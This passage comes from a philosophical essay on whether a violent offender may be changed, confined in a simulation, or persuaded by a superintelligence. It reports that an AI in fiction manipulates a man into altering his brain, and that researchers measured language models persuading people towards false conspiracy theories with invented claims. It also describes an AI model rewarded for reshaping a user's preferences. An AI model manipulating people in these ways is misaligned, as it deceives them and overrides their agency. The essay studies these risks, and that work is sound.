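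Dore-Horgan considers the objection that such an offer could harm the self-esteem of prisoners who would rather reform by their own efforts but feel obliged to accept. She replies that some people also feel ashamed of accepting state housing, and nobody concludes that they have no right to it. This is a fair reply about self-esteem, but it does less to answer the worry about pressure, because refusing state housing doesn't usually keep people in prison.

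A right to be offered treatment is also different from a right to a shorter sentence for accepting it. While Karl is serving the ten years he deserves, officials could offer him the procedure without changing his release date. If he accepted, there would be little reason to doubt his consent. Once he has served those years, treatment is much harder to separate from release. If the state is holding him only because he is dangerous, accepting the procedure would lead to his release even if nobody had proposed a bargain.

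Ligthart and colleagues suggest borrowing safeguards from the European rules on medical research in prisons. These include approval by an ethics board, a direct benefit to the prisoner or else minimal risk and burden, and the freedom to withdraw at any time. Karl couldn't withdraw from a permanent change to his brain. He could stop taking a monthly injection, although stopping might mean going back to prison. He would face the same choice before each injection, but he would know from experience what both lives were like.

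## Would it be better to leave the person in a pleasant illusion?

Officials could protect strangers by changing Karl's surroundings instead of his character. Suppose they move him into a simulated city that looks and feels real. He keeps his temper and tastes. When a man insults him, he can break the man's jaw, but the man is part of a program and feels nothing. The designers arrange Karl's days so well that he comes to rate his life at 7, the same as after the procedure.

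The procedure would change what Karl feels and wants but leave him among real people. The simulation would let him keep his desires, but it would cut him off from everyone and might deceive him about almost everything. It would also affect his mind, though at least nobody would have set out to replace his desires. Electrodes that made him see a street would alter his mental states by purely physical means, as the housemate did to Lucien, and they would do it all day. A headset would work through his senses, but years in a city built to please him might still make him vainer or crueller.

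### Nozick's machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined scientists who could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you actually floated in a tank. You would choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out briefly to choose the next two. Inside, you would think it was all really happening. Other people could plug in too, so you wouldn't need to stay outside to look after them.

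Nozick expected most readers to refuse the machine, and suggested three reasons. People want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly. And the machine would limit them to a world no deeper than humans can construct.

He then imagined a transformation machine, which would turn you into any sort of person you wanted to be, and a result machine, which would have any effect on the world that you would have had. He thought these machines would still leave something out, because people want to live their own lives in contact with reality. In 1989 he added that few of us would want our children to have happy lives that depended on deceptions they never detected, with friends who secretly mocked them and partners who secretly cheated.

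Some of this applies to Karl. In the simulated city he could never make a real friend or do a job that anyone needed. But he wouldn't be a blob. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, points out that a machine could improve the options people seem to have and still let them choose. A man who makes choices can be patient or cruel even in fake surroundings, and Karl would still be a violent man, though he would have no victims.

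Nozick was also asking whether life in the machine would be the best possible life, and he set aside comparisons with terrible alternatives such as torture. Karl's alternatives are a life he rates at 2, a cell, and a procedure he has refused. Someone could agree with Nozick that reality matters and still think the simulation was better for Karl than any of these.

### What people choose

Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse the machine partly because they don't want to leave the life they know, so he reversed the story. In his version, a stranger comes to your door, explains that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to return to reality. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he put this question to students who had never studied philosophy. He told some of them nothing about their real lives, and told others that they were really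 in a maximum-security prison or were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) tested Nozick's original story and then a new one about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences. Participants said which life would be best for him from now on. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) asked American adults whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine, and asked another group the same question after telling them that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

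| Choice | Machine | Reality |
|---|---:|---:|
| Enter Nozick's original machine | 16% | 84% |
| Leave a machine for a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| Leave a machine for an undescribed real life | 46% | 54% |
| Leave a machine for a rich artist's life in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
| Boris, if the machine is much more enjoyable | 55% | 45% |
| Boris, if both lives are equally happy | 10% | 90% |
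| Accept a permanent place in a machine | 42% | 58% |
| The same, after family and friends have entered their own | 68% | 32% |

People seem to be attached to whatever life they already have, rather than to reality or pleasure alone. If they cared only about reality, nearly everyone already in a machine would leave it, and if they cared only about pleasure, most would leave for Monaco and most would enter Nozick's machine. When De Brigard stressed to another group that real life was nothing like the life they knew, 59% stayed in the machine.

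De Brigard had only 24 students in each of the three versions in the table, so chance alone could easily move a result by 20 percentage points. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that De Brigard's students would have lost everyone they knew by leaving, which is a better reason to stay than habit. Weijers's results support Smith, since the share who would enter a machine rose by 26 points when family and friends were no longer outside. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still thinks that a bias towards the status quo and a dislike of risk help to explain people's choices.

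Rowland thinks many people value both pleasure and reality but will give up reality to escape a very unpleasant life. That fits the large difference between the prison and Monaco. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* objects that Rowland's participants couldn't answer that Boris's two equally happy lives were equally good. But participants did explain their answers, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference. A more serious problem is that Boris loses no happiness by living in reality in this version, so even someone who strongly suspects that only pleasure matters might choose reality to be on the safe side. The 90% figure suggests most people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much.

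So it would not be strange for a man who rates his life at 2 to accept a place in the simulated city. But none of these surveys asked whether officials may put someone in a machine against his will. People's attachment to the familiar also makes it harder to interpret what Karl says. It may partly explain why he refuses the procedure, and once he had settled into the simulated city, it might make him want to stay, whether or not it had been right to move him.

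Another experiment compares a simulated life with something closer to the procedure. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hindriks and Douven found that 29% of people would choose an experience machine, but 53% would choose a pill that offered the pleasure without hiding the real world. This suggests that some people would rather have their feelings changed than lose touch with the world, although some may just find pills less alarming than electrodes and tanks. Karl may be an exception, because he wants to keep his anger.

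### Should he know where he is?

Officials could tell Karl that the city is simulated, or they could move him there while he sleeps and let him think his old life is continuing. The two options would protect strangers equally well but treat Karl very differently.

| | The procedure | A simulation he knows about | A simulation he doesn't know about |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials change | His feelings and desires | His surroundings | His surroundings, while deceiving him about them |
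| Real company | Yes | Visitors, if officials allow them | None, though he believes he has it |
| Can he object afterwards? | Yes, but with new values | Yes | No, because he doesn't know |
| Can officials reverse it? | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes, but he may have lost years to a lie |

Karl's life might be less pleasant if he were told that the world around him was an illusion. He might get little satisfaction from breaking a jaw he knew wasn't real, and might rate this life at 4 instead of 7. But he could complain to a court, and ask every year to go to an ordinary prison or have the procedure instead. His sister could also visit through a headset, and although he could still insult her, he couldn't hit her. Her visits would answer part of Nozick's objection that people in the machine are alone in their illusions.

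In the hidden version, he might fall in love with a program, or spend years feeling guilty about a man he never really hurt. The philosopher Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who dies happy, believing that his family and colleagues love him, when they were all deceiving him for their own gain. Most people think the businessman's life went worse than that of a man who really was loved. Bramble adds that it still seems bad for someone if another person connects him to a machine in his sleep, even though he made no decision that the machine would need to erase from his memory.

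Strangers would be just as safe if Karl knew the truth, so only his own happiness could justify deceiving him. The deception would therefore be paternalistic even if the confinement wasn't. It would also deny him the chance to say that he would rather be less happy and know where he was.

The designers would also have to avoid making his companions in the city so lifelike that some had minds and could suffer, because then his violence would have victims again.

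### Should anyone improve Lars?

In the web story *Friendship is Optimal*, by the pseudonymous Iceman, almost the whole human race comes to live in simulations. According to the storytelling website TV Tropes, a games company builds an artificial intelligence in the form of a pony princess, with the sole goal of satisfying people's values "through friendship and ponies". It copies people's minds into a virtual world, destroying their bodies, and designs surroundings to suit each person. The essay *MLP* describes readers as split fairly evenly over whether this world was a utopia or a horrifying dystopia.

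Lars, who works for the company, thinks ponies are girly and has a miserable first month as one. The AI manoeuvres him into asking for a change to his brain, then makes the change so that he enjoys his new body. He then spends most of his time getting drunk and having sex. Nobody in this world grows old, so he could go on almost for ever.

Readers have argued online about whether the AI should help Lars want something better. His critics said a life of satisfied instincts is barely human, and that his tastes isolate him. People often come to love things they once avoided, so perhaps he could too. The critics wanted the AI to give him experiences that would leave him dissatisfied enough to question his own preferences. They thought its superior understanding might permit it to do things that would be abusive if a human did them.

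His defenders replied that nobody has a duty to keep improving. Lars might like his life, want to go on liking it, and have no other wish that conflicts with this. Others may tell him facts he doesn't know, point out conflicts among his wishes or offer him new moral arguments, because if these persuade him, the changed man will have developed out of the old one. But they may not exploit a quirk in his brain to overwrite what he wants. His defenders accepted that doctors sometimes break this rule when they treat mental illness, and that this does good on balance. But they argued that Lars's case is different because he already lives in a world where he can do as he likes without hurting anyone, and doctors can't send a deranged man to such a world.

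The critics answered that no human mind is perfectly consistent, so a completely coherent Lars couldn't exist. That is probably true, but it doesn't entitle anyone to choose for him. A man who wants both to lose weight and to eat cake has inconsistent wishes, but he should still decide for himself what to eat.

Lars's defenders seem right that nobody should force him to change, but his critics are right that others could do more for him than satisfy his present tastes. If nobody ever offers him anything except drink and sex, he won't find out whether he would enjoy building a boat. His contentment is also weak evidence that this life suited the man who first arrived, because the AI had altered his brain to make him content.

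Karl's situation in the simulated city would be similar, except that nobody would have altered his tastes. People could offer him better company and argue with him about his anger for as long as he was willing to listen. If he were still miserable there, they would have more reason to keep trying than they have with Lars, but they would gain no new right to use force.

### Does undeserved confinement have to be pleasant?

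Once Karl has served the ten years he deserves, officials who keep him in the simulated city are confining him for other people's benefit. If he has never hurt anyone, that is true from the start. The philosopher Saul Smilansky has argued that we owe a great deal to people we confine when they don't deserve it. He uses this to argue against hard determinism, the view that nobody deserves punishment because nobody ultimately chooses what sort of person to be. Kimberly Ferzan sets out his argument in a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend one another's work. It runs roughly like this.

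1. If hard determinism is true, criminals don't deserve to suffer.
2. Society still has to separate them from everyone else.
3. It does this for its own benefit, so it owes them compensation, just as it would if it took their property.
4. The places where they live must therefore be as secure as prisons but otherwise resemble five-star hotels. Smilansky calls this "funishment".
5. Funishment makes crime attractive, so more people commit crimes, and law-abiding people become less safe while paying for more hotels.

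Smilansky concludes in *Hard Determinism and Punishment* that the practices hard determinism requires would be morally bad even by its own standards. In *Deontology and Deterrence for Free Will Deniers*, Vilhauer proposes a solution to the problem, which he also describes as compensation so large that it would encourage crime.

The debt doesn't depend on hard determinism. People who believe in desert also owe Karl something if they hold him for longer than he deserves. A simulated city might be an inexpensive way to compensate him, since designers could copy it for the next prisoner at little cost. But the problem of deterrence would remain. In Weijers's survey, 42% of people thought they should accept a permanent place in a machine, so many might regard the city as a prize.

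Making offenders serve a prison sentence first would not always remove the attraction of committing a crime. Suppose a man expects to live 40 more years and would rate each year at 3, for a total of 120. If he commits a serious assault, he will spend ten years in prison at 1 and then 30 years in the simulation at 7, for a total of 220. A government could solve this by opening the simulation to anyone who wanted it. The man could then enter without hurting anybody, and an assault would only put him in prison for ten years first.

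Compensation also has to be something the person values. If Karl mainly wants to live among real people, a city of programs doesn't make up for losing them. And if he doesn't know that he lives in such a city, he can't say whether the compensation is enough.

### What is left once others are safe?

The case for changing Karl without giving him a choice was strongest if he was too violent for any humane prison to hold safely. In the simulated city he couldn't reach guards or other prisoners, so even that reason would disappear. If he had been liable to the procedure as a means of defence, he no longer would be, because defensive force has to be necessary. But no such simulation exists. A prisoner today could take off his headset and attack a nurse, so the safety argument still matters for the few people whom prisons can't hold safely.

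Karl's own good would still be a reason for the procedure. If his happiness were still at 2 in the simulation, the procedure would raise it by five points. If it were already at 7, the procedure would make him no happier, but it would give him the chance of real friends and useful work. These are good reasons to keep offering him the procedure. Forcing it on him for these reasons would be hard paternalism, and protecting strangers would no longer help justify it.

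Other people may also want him back from the illusion. His mother might miss him, and his victims might want a sincere apology. But a mother isn't entitled to a son with a different character, and a forced change would make the apology worth less to many victims.

If officials impose the simulation on everyone who looks dangerous, they will harm people too. Of a hundred men like Karl, forty would have hurt nobody, and they would be taken out of their real lives for no benefit to anyone else. A man with a wife and children outside might prefer the procedure to a simulated family, and officials should let him choose it.

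## If a superintelligence persuaded people to be changed, would their consent count?

In the simulated city, people could keep arguing with Karl about his anger for as long as he would listen. Suppose one of them is a superintelligence, a mind far better than any human's at almost everything, including conversation. It doesn't lie to him, threaten him or offer him early release. After a few afternoons, he says he now sees why he should have the procedure, and he signs the form. He has the mental capacity to decide and knows what he is agreeing to, so his consent seems valid, and if it is, nobody needs to justify forcing him.

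There is an optimistic argument that a superintelligence could make miserable, dangerous people happier and safer without overriding anyone. People often resort to force when they can't get others to agree. A mind that fully understood both a change and the person listening could explain the change well enough for them to accept it. But it might be just as good at persuading people to accept changes that would ruin them.

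### A kindly species that doesn't ask

Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) describes benevolent change without persuasion. A human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children and think it virtuous. The Superhappies have abolished suffering among themselves and can't bear for anyone else to suffer. They propose a compromise in which all three species change. Humans would lose their capacity to suffer and adopt a harmless version of the Babyeaters' custom, eating babies that never become conscious. The Superhappies are much stronger than the humans and intend to go ahead even if the humans refuse. In one ending they do. In the other, the humans cut off the Superhappies' route to the rest of humanity, killing 15 billion of their own people.

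The humans are in a weak position to complain, because they had been ready to use force to stop the Babyeaters for the sake of the children. Some readers thought a painless life wasn't nearly bad enough to justify killing 15 billion people to prevent it. Another replied that the Superhappies couldn't remove only pain. People without shame or guilt would behave worse, so the Superhappies would have to weaken their aggression too, and each fix would require another until little that was human remained.

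Suppose a brilliant Superhappy ambassador had talked every human into accepting the plan. That should satisfy someone who objects only to the force, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks the resulting life would be a disaster. They may be more alarmed, because nobody was left to resist it.

### Accepting almost anything in small steps

Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, have argued that a ban on lies, threats and addiction wouldn't restrain a superintelligence much. It could introduce a horrifying plan gradually. It might start with a familiar comparison and wait until people were comfortable with each idea before moving on to the next. No step would seem large, but people could end up accepting the opposite of what they first believed.

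One reply is that being horrified by a plan in advance doesn't prove it wrong. A farmer in 1650 would have been appalled to hear that surgeons would one day cut the hearts out of dead people and sew them into living ones. A patient teacher could have persuaded him in small steps, explaining circulation, then brain death, then the wishes of donors. Children also learn mathematics in small steps, so small steps don't by themselves make persuasion wrong.

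Another reply, from Lars's defenders, is that persuading him with facts and arguments differs from exploiting a quirk in his brain. Their critics answered that the two can have the same result, because a clever enough arguer can use every inconsistency in a person's wishes to sway them.

The critics have a point, because people can usually resolve a conflict among their wishes in more than one way. Suppose Karl wants strangers to fear him and also wants his sister to visit. He could give up either wish. A persuader who mentions his sister whenever he is lonely will probably get him to give up wanting to be feared, while one who reminds him of old insults whenever he feels humiliated will probably get him to give up wanting her to visit. Both would be using true statements and fair arguments. To leave the choice with Karl, the persuader would have to show him both options at a time when his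 mood didn't favour either.

### A method that could produce any belief

In *Hacking humans*, Armstrong (2017) distinguishes three things people may mean when they worry about an AI "hacking" a person. The AI might get him to do one particular thing, change what he values, or destroy his independence. In the discussion, a commenter asked how this differed from what a charismatic human does. Armstrong answered that people judge methods of persuasion partly by how well they work. They accept a quiet twenty-minute chat but consider it brainwashing to keep someone awake for twenty days while repeating the same message, and an AI might get the results of brainwashing from the chat.

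The commenter doubted that effectiveness was the whole explanation. It can't be, because keeping someone awake for twenty days would be wrong even if it never changed his mind. Armstrong then proposed a more precise test, which is whether an AI working under certain conditions could convince any human of any belief. If it could, those conditions don't limit its power, and the process is unlikely to lead people to the truth.

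For example, suppose there is an even chance that the procedure would be good for Karl overall. If the superintelligence would persuade him 99% of the time whether or not the procedure was good for him, his agreement leaves the chance at 50%. If it would succeed 99% of the time when the procedure was good for him and only 20% of the time when it wasn't, his agreement raises the chance to about 83%. Armstrong adds that a method could avoid this fault and still be dangerous. One example would be a persuader who could convince people of anything except that two and two make five.

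Besides serving as evidence, however, consent gives permission, and people can give permission for poor reasons. If a man buys a boat because the salesman was charming, the purchase is still valid. Karl's consent could likewise be valid even if it was no evidence that the procedure was good for him. The more serious worry is that Karl may not have made the decision. If the superintelligence could have made him agree or refuse as it pleased, the outcome depended on what it wanted, even though Karl signed.

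A defender might compare the superintelligence to Frankfurt's mechanism, which could force a decision but never acts. Having the power to talk Karl into anything isn't the same as using it. If the superintelligence gave him only the reasons a good friend might have given, and would have stopped if they had failed, the decision seems to be his. So we have to ask what it would have done if he had kept saying no. Suppose each conversation had a 5% chance of winning him over, and the superintelligence would have kept trying until he signed. The chance that he would sign within 100 conversations was more than 99%.

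Karl already knows that he would be happier and that strangers would be safer. The superintelligence could describe calm more vividly or show him that his wishes conflict, but to persuade him it might have to change what he cares about. If it talked him out of wanting to be angry, he might become calm without any procedure. The most important change would then happen during the conversation, and a consent form that mentioned only the procedure would come too late to cover it.

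### How persuasive is AI already?

Nobody can test a superintelligence, but researchers have measured how well existing AI systems persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the model. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by about 16 points, or 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of one model, GPT-4o, remained.

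Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than a point. Telling the models to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best, but the more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. A newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower.

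The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Among models they trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The trade-off between the two may therefore come from how developers train and instruct their models, and a superintelligence might not need to say anything false to persuade people.

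*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled humans in written conversations with 6,923 people. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by 21p, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7p.

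Much of this advantage came from quantity. AI replied with nearly 300 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. So these results show what happens when a machine can produce far more claims than anyone can check. They are weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might find the one sentence that would change Karl's mind.

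Persuading someone to act can also differ from convincing him. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the conversations that changed opinions the most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. So officials who want to know whether Karl really agrees should not rely on his signature alone.

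### Does truth have an advantage?

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) came close to applying Armstrong's test. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it, as instructed. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table shows how far participants' belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100.

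| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

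Apart from the version of GPT-4o told to use only true claims, these models moved people towards false theories roughly as well as away from them. One participant began 49% confident that the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after an AI argued for the theory, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims. If a person's confidence depends that much on who spoke last, their agreement with either speaker isn't much of an endorsement.

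People were also poor at noticing when an AI misled them. Participants in the first of these experiments rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against them. In the comparison with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether people felt the persuader had made things up.

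Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Another model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points among people it was supposed to convince. So developers can build a persuader that works better for true conclusions than for false ones, though most of the models Costello and colleagues tested weren't like that.

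When told to use only true claims, GPT-4o could still promote conspiracy theories, though its power to do so fell by about two-thirds. A persuader can mislead by choosing which truths to mention. Suppose the superintelligence introduces Karl to ten men who have had the procedure, all of them delighted. If the men were picked at random, the chance of this would be about 60% if 95% of patients are delighted, but only about 0.1% if half are. Meeting them would therefore be strong evidence for the higher rate. But if the superintelligence picked them because they were delighted, it could have found ten in either case, so they tell Karl almost nothing about his own chances, even if everything they say is true.

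### Would hidden persuasion work better?

A superintelligence might try to change Karl without his noticing, by dropping hints into conversations about football or the weather. The best evidence so far suggests that current AI does this badly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in daily life. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

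The eight weeks of hints moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as far. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hints shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the conversation by 21. Four in ten people in the hints group never saw a hint. Those who did weren't much affected, and the group as a whole was slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them.

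Today's systems therefore seem to depend on people being willing to sit through an argument. Most people are busy with other things, but a man in confinement may have few other visitors and so be more willing to listen. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also points out that research on AI persuasion has mostly dealt with public policy and with participants in Western countries. None of these experiments tried to persuade anyone to give up part of his character. People would probably resist that more than a change in their views on basic income, though a superintelligence would also be far more persuasive than any chatbot in the experiments.

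### Which version of the person should it satisfy?

Even a persuader that tried only to please Karl would have to choose between the preferences he has now and those he would have after being persuaded. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. Developers usually train an AI to satisfy people's preferences as if these were fixed. In the paper's model, the AI's actions can change them. θ stands for a person's state of mind, and he scores the AI's actions differently in different states.

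In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He doesn't want to see them, but seeing them once will make him a believer who wants more. He scores the first showing at −100 and, once converted, scores each later one at +100. An AI that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 from three showings, so it does best by converting him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose scores should count, and find problems with all of them. If only the final Bob's scores count, the AI may do anything to him that ends in his approval, which is also the problem with treating later gratitude as consent. They think the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings resembles this rule and could reward flattery. If only the original Bob's scores count, the AI may hold him to his original wishes even after he has good reason to abandon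 them.

Their most cautious rule allows an AI to follow a plan π only if every version of the person whom it could bring about would expect to do at least as well as if it did nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every reachable θ.

Here EU_θ is the total score that the person in state θ would expect to give. Karl's procedure fails the rule because, in the invented scores used earlier, the changed Karl prefers the new life by 7 to 1, but the present Karl prefers the old one by 2 to 1. The rule protects him, but Carroll and colleagues admit that it may forbid almost everything. It could stop an AI from talking an alcoholic out of drinking if there were any reachable state in which he would rather drink.

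In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann argues that AI should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. For Ammann, whether a change is legitimate depends on how it happens, not on whether the new values are better. Ammann gives the example of three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he goes to concerts until he loves it. Elsa comes to love it because a cult uses drugs and psychological pressure on her, and Finley because a recommendation system keeps playing videos about it. Daniel's change seems fine, Elsa's doesn't, and Finley's is somewhere in between. Ammann suggests that much of the difference depends on how far people direct the process themselves and can slow, redirect or stop it.

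This fits Karl better than the cautious rule does, because it allows him to change his mind. Conversations that he could end at any time might be legitimate even if they left him with new values. It helps less with the procedure itself, because a patient can't direct an operation while it is happening, so his control has to come beforehand. Ammann also warns against preventing legitimate changes. Officials who never let anyone discuss Karl's anger with him would be protecting an attitude that he might have outgrown.

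### What AI developers' rules say

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. It adds that if a model wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid a model to steer users towards its own agenda, and count hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering. That would rule out using the ten delighted patients, at least if the superintelligence chose them for its own ends.

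AI companies have differed on whether to track persuasion as a large-scale danger. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking it under its Preparedness Framework and left it mainly to the Model Spec and its rules for users. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI, but only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm, so the ban might not cover a persuader that left Karl happier and everyone else safer.

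Written rules also don't guarantee behaviour. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 shortly after publishing its constitution, yet in the conspiracy experiments the model tried to convince people 97% of the time when researchers told it to and allowed it to invent evidence. Developers' rules allow models to argue a side on request. Officials who wanted Karl to sign would be the ones making that request, so he would need protection from them as well as from the machine.

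### What would make Karl's agreement count?

Officials could start by having the superintelligence tell Karl that it hoped he would accept the procedure, and describe the man he would become, so that he knew where its arguments were leading before he heard them. Officials could also record every conversation and let outsiders check for omissions. They could then ask the same system to argue just as hard against the procedure. If Karl agreed with whichever side he had heard last, his agreement would count for little. This test would be risky, though, because a superintelligence arguing for anger might leave him angrier than before.

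Waiting would help with present systems. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, usually about ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If Karl still wanted the procedure after ten months without further persuasion, that would be much better evidence of consent than a signature on the day. Waiting is an imperfect test, because people forget good arguments as well as bad ones, and a superintelligence might produce changes that last. Short, slow replies from the AI would also give him more chance to think of objections.

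Independent advice is harder to arrange. A human adviser would have little hope of beating a superintelligence in an argument, given that elite debaters already lose to much weaker systems. But the adviser could still help by checking facts, finding patients who regretted the procedure and asking Karl to explain his decision in his own words. Corrections worked in the conspiracy experiments, leaving people less convinced than they had been at the start. Another AI made those corrections, however, so Karl might need an AI of his own, built by people who don't care whether he signs.

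None of this would be enough unless he could really refuse. Officials would have to fix the number of conversations in advance and accept his answer at the end. If his release depended on his answer, the questions about coercive offers would apply here too. He should also be free not to listen at all. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* quotes the worry that taking arguments at face value could become a "security vulnerability". A man who knows he can't tell a superintelligence's good arguments from its bad ones may be sensible to refuse to listen, and officials shouldn't treat his refusal as proof that he is unreasonable.

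If Karl had all these protections and still wanted the procedure months later, his consent should count. Other people shape everyone's values to some extent, and it would be unfair to ignore his decision just because a very able adviser helped him reach it. But if the superintelligence would have kept trying to persuade him until he signed, the officials who set it to work would have changed his mind without his consent, and they would need the same justification as for forcing the procedure on him.
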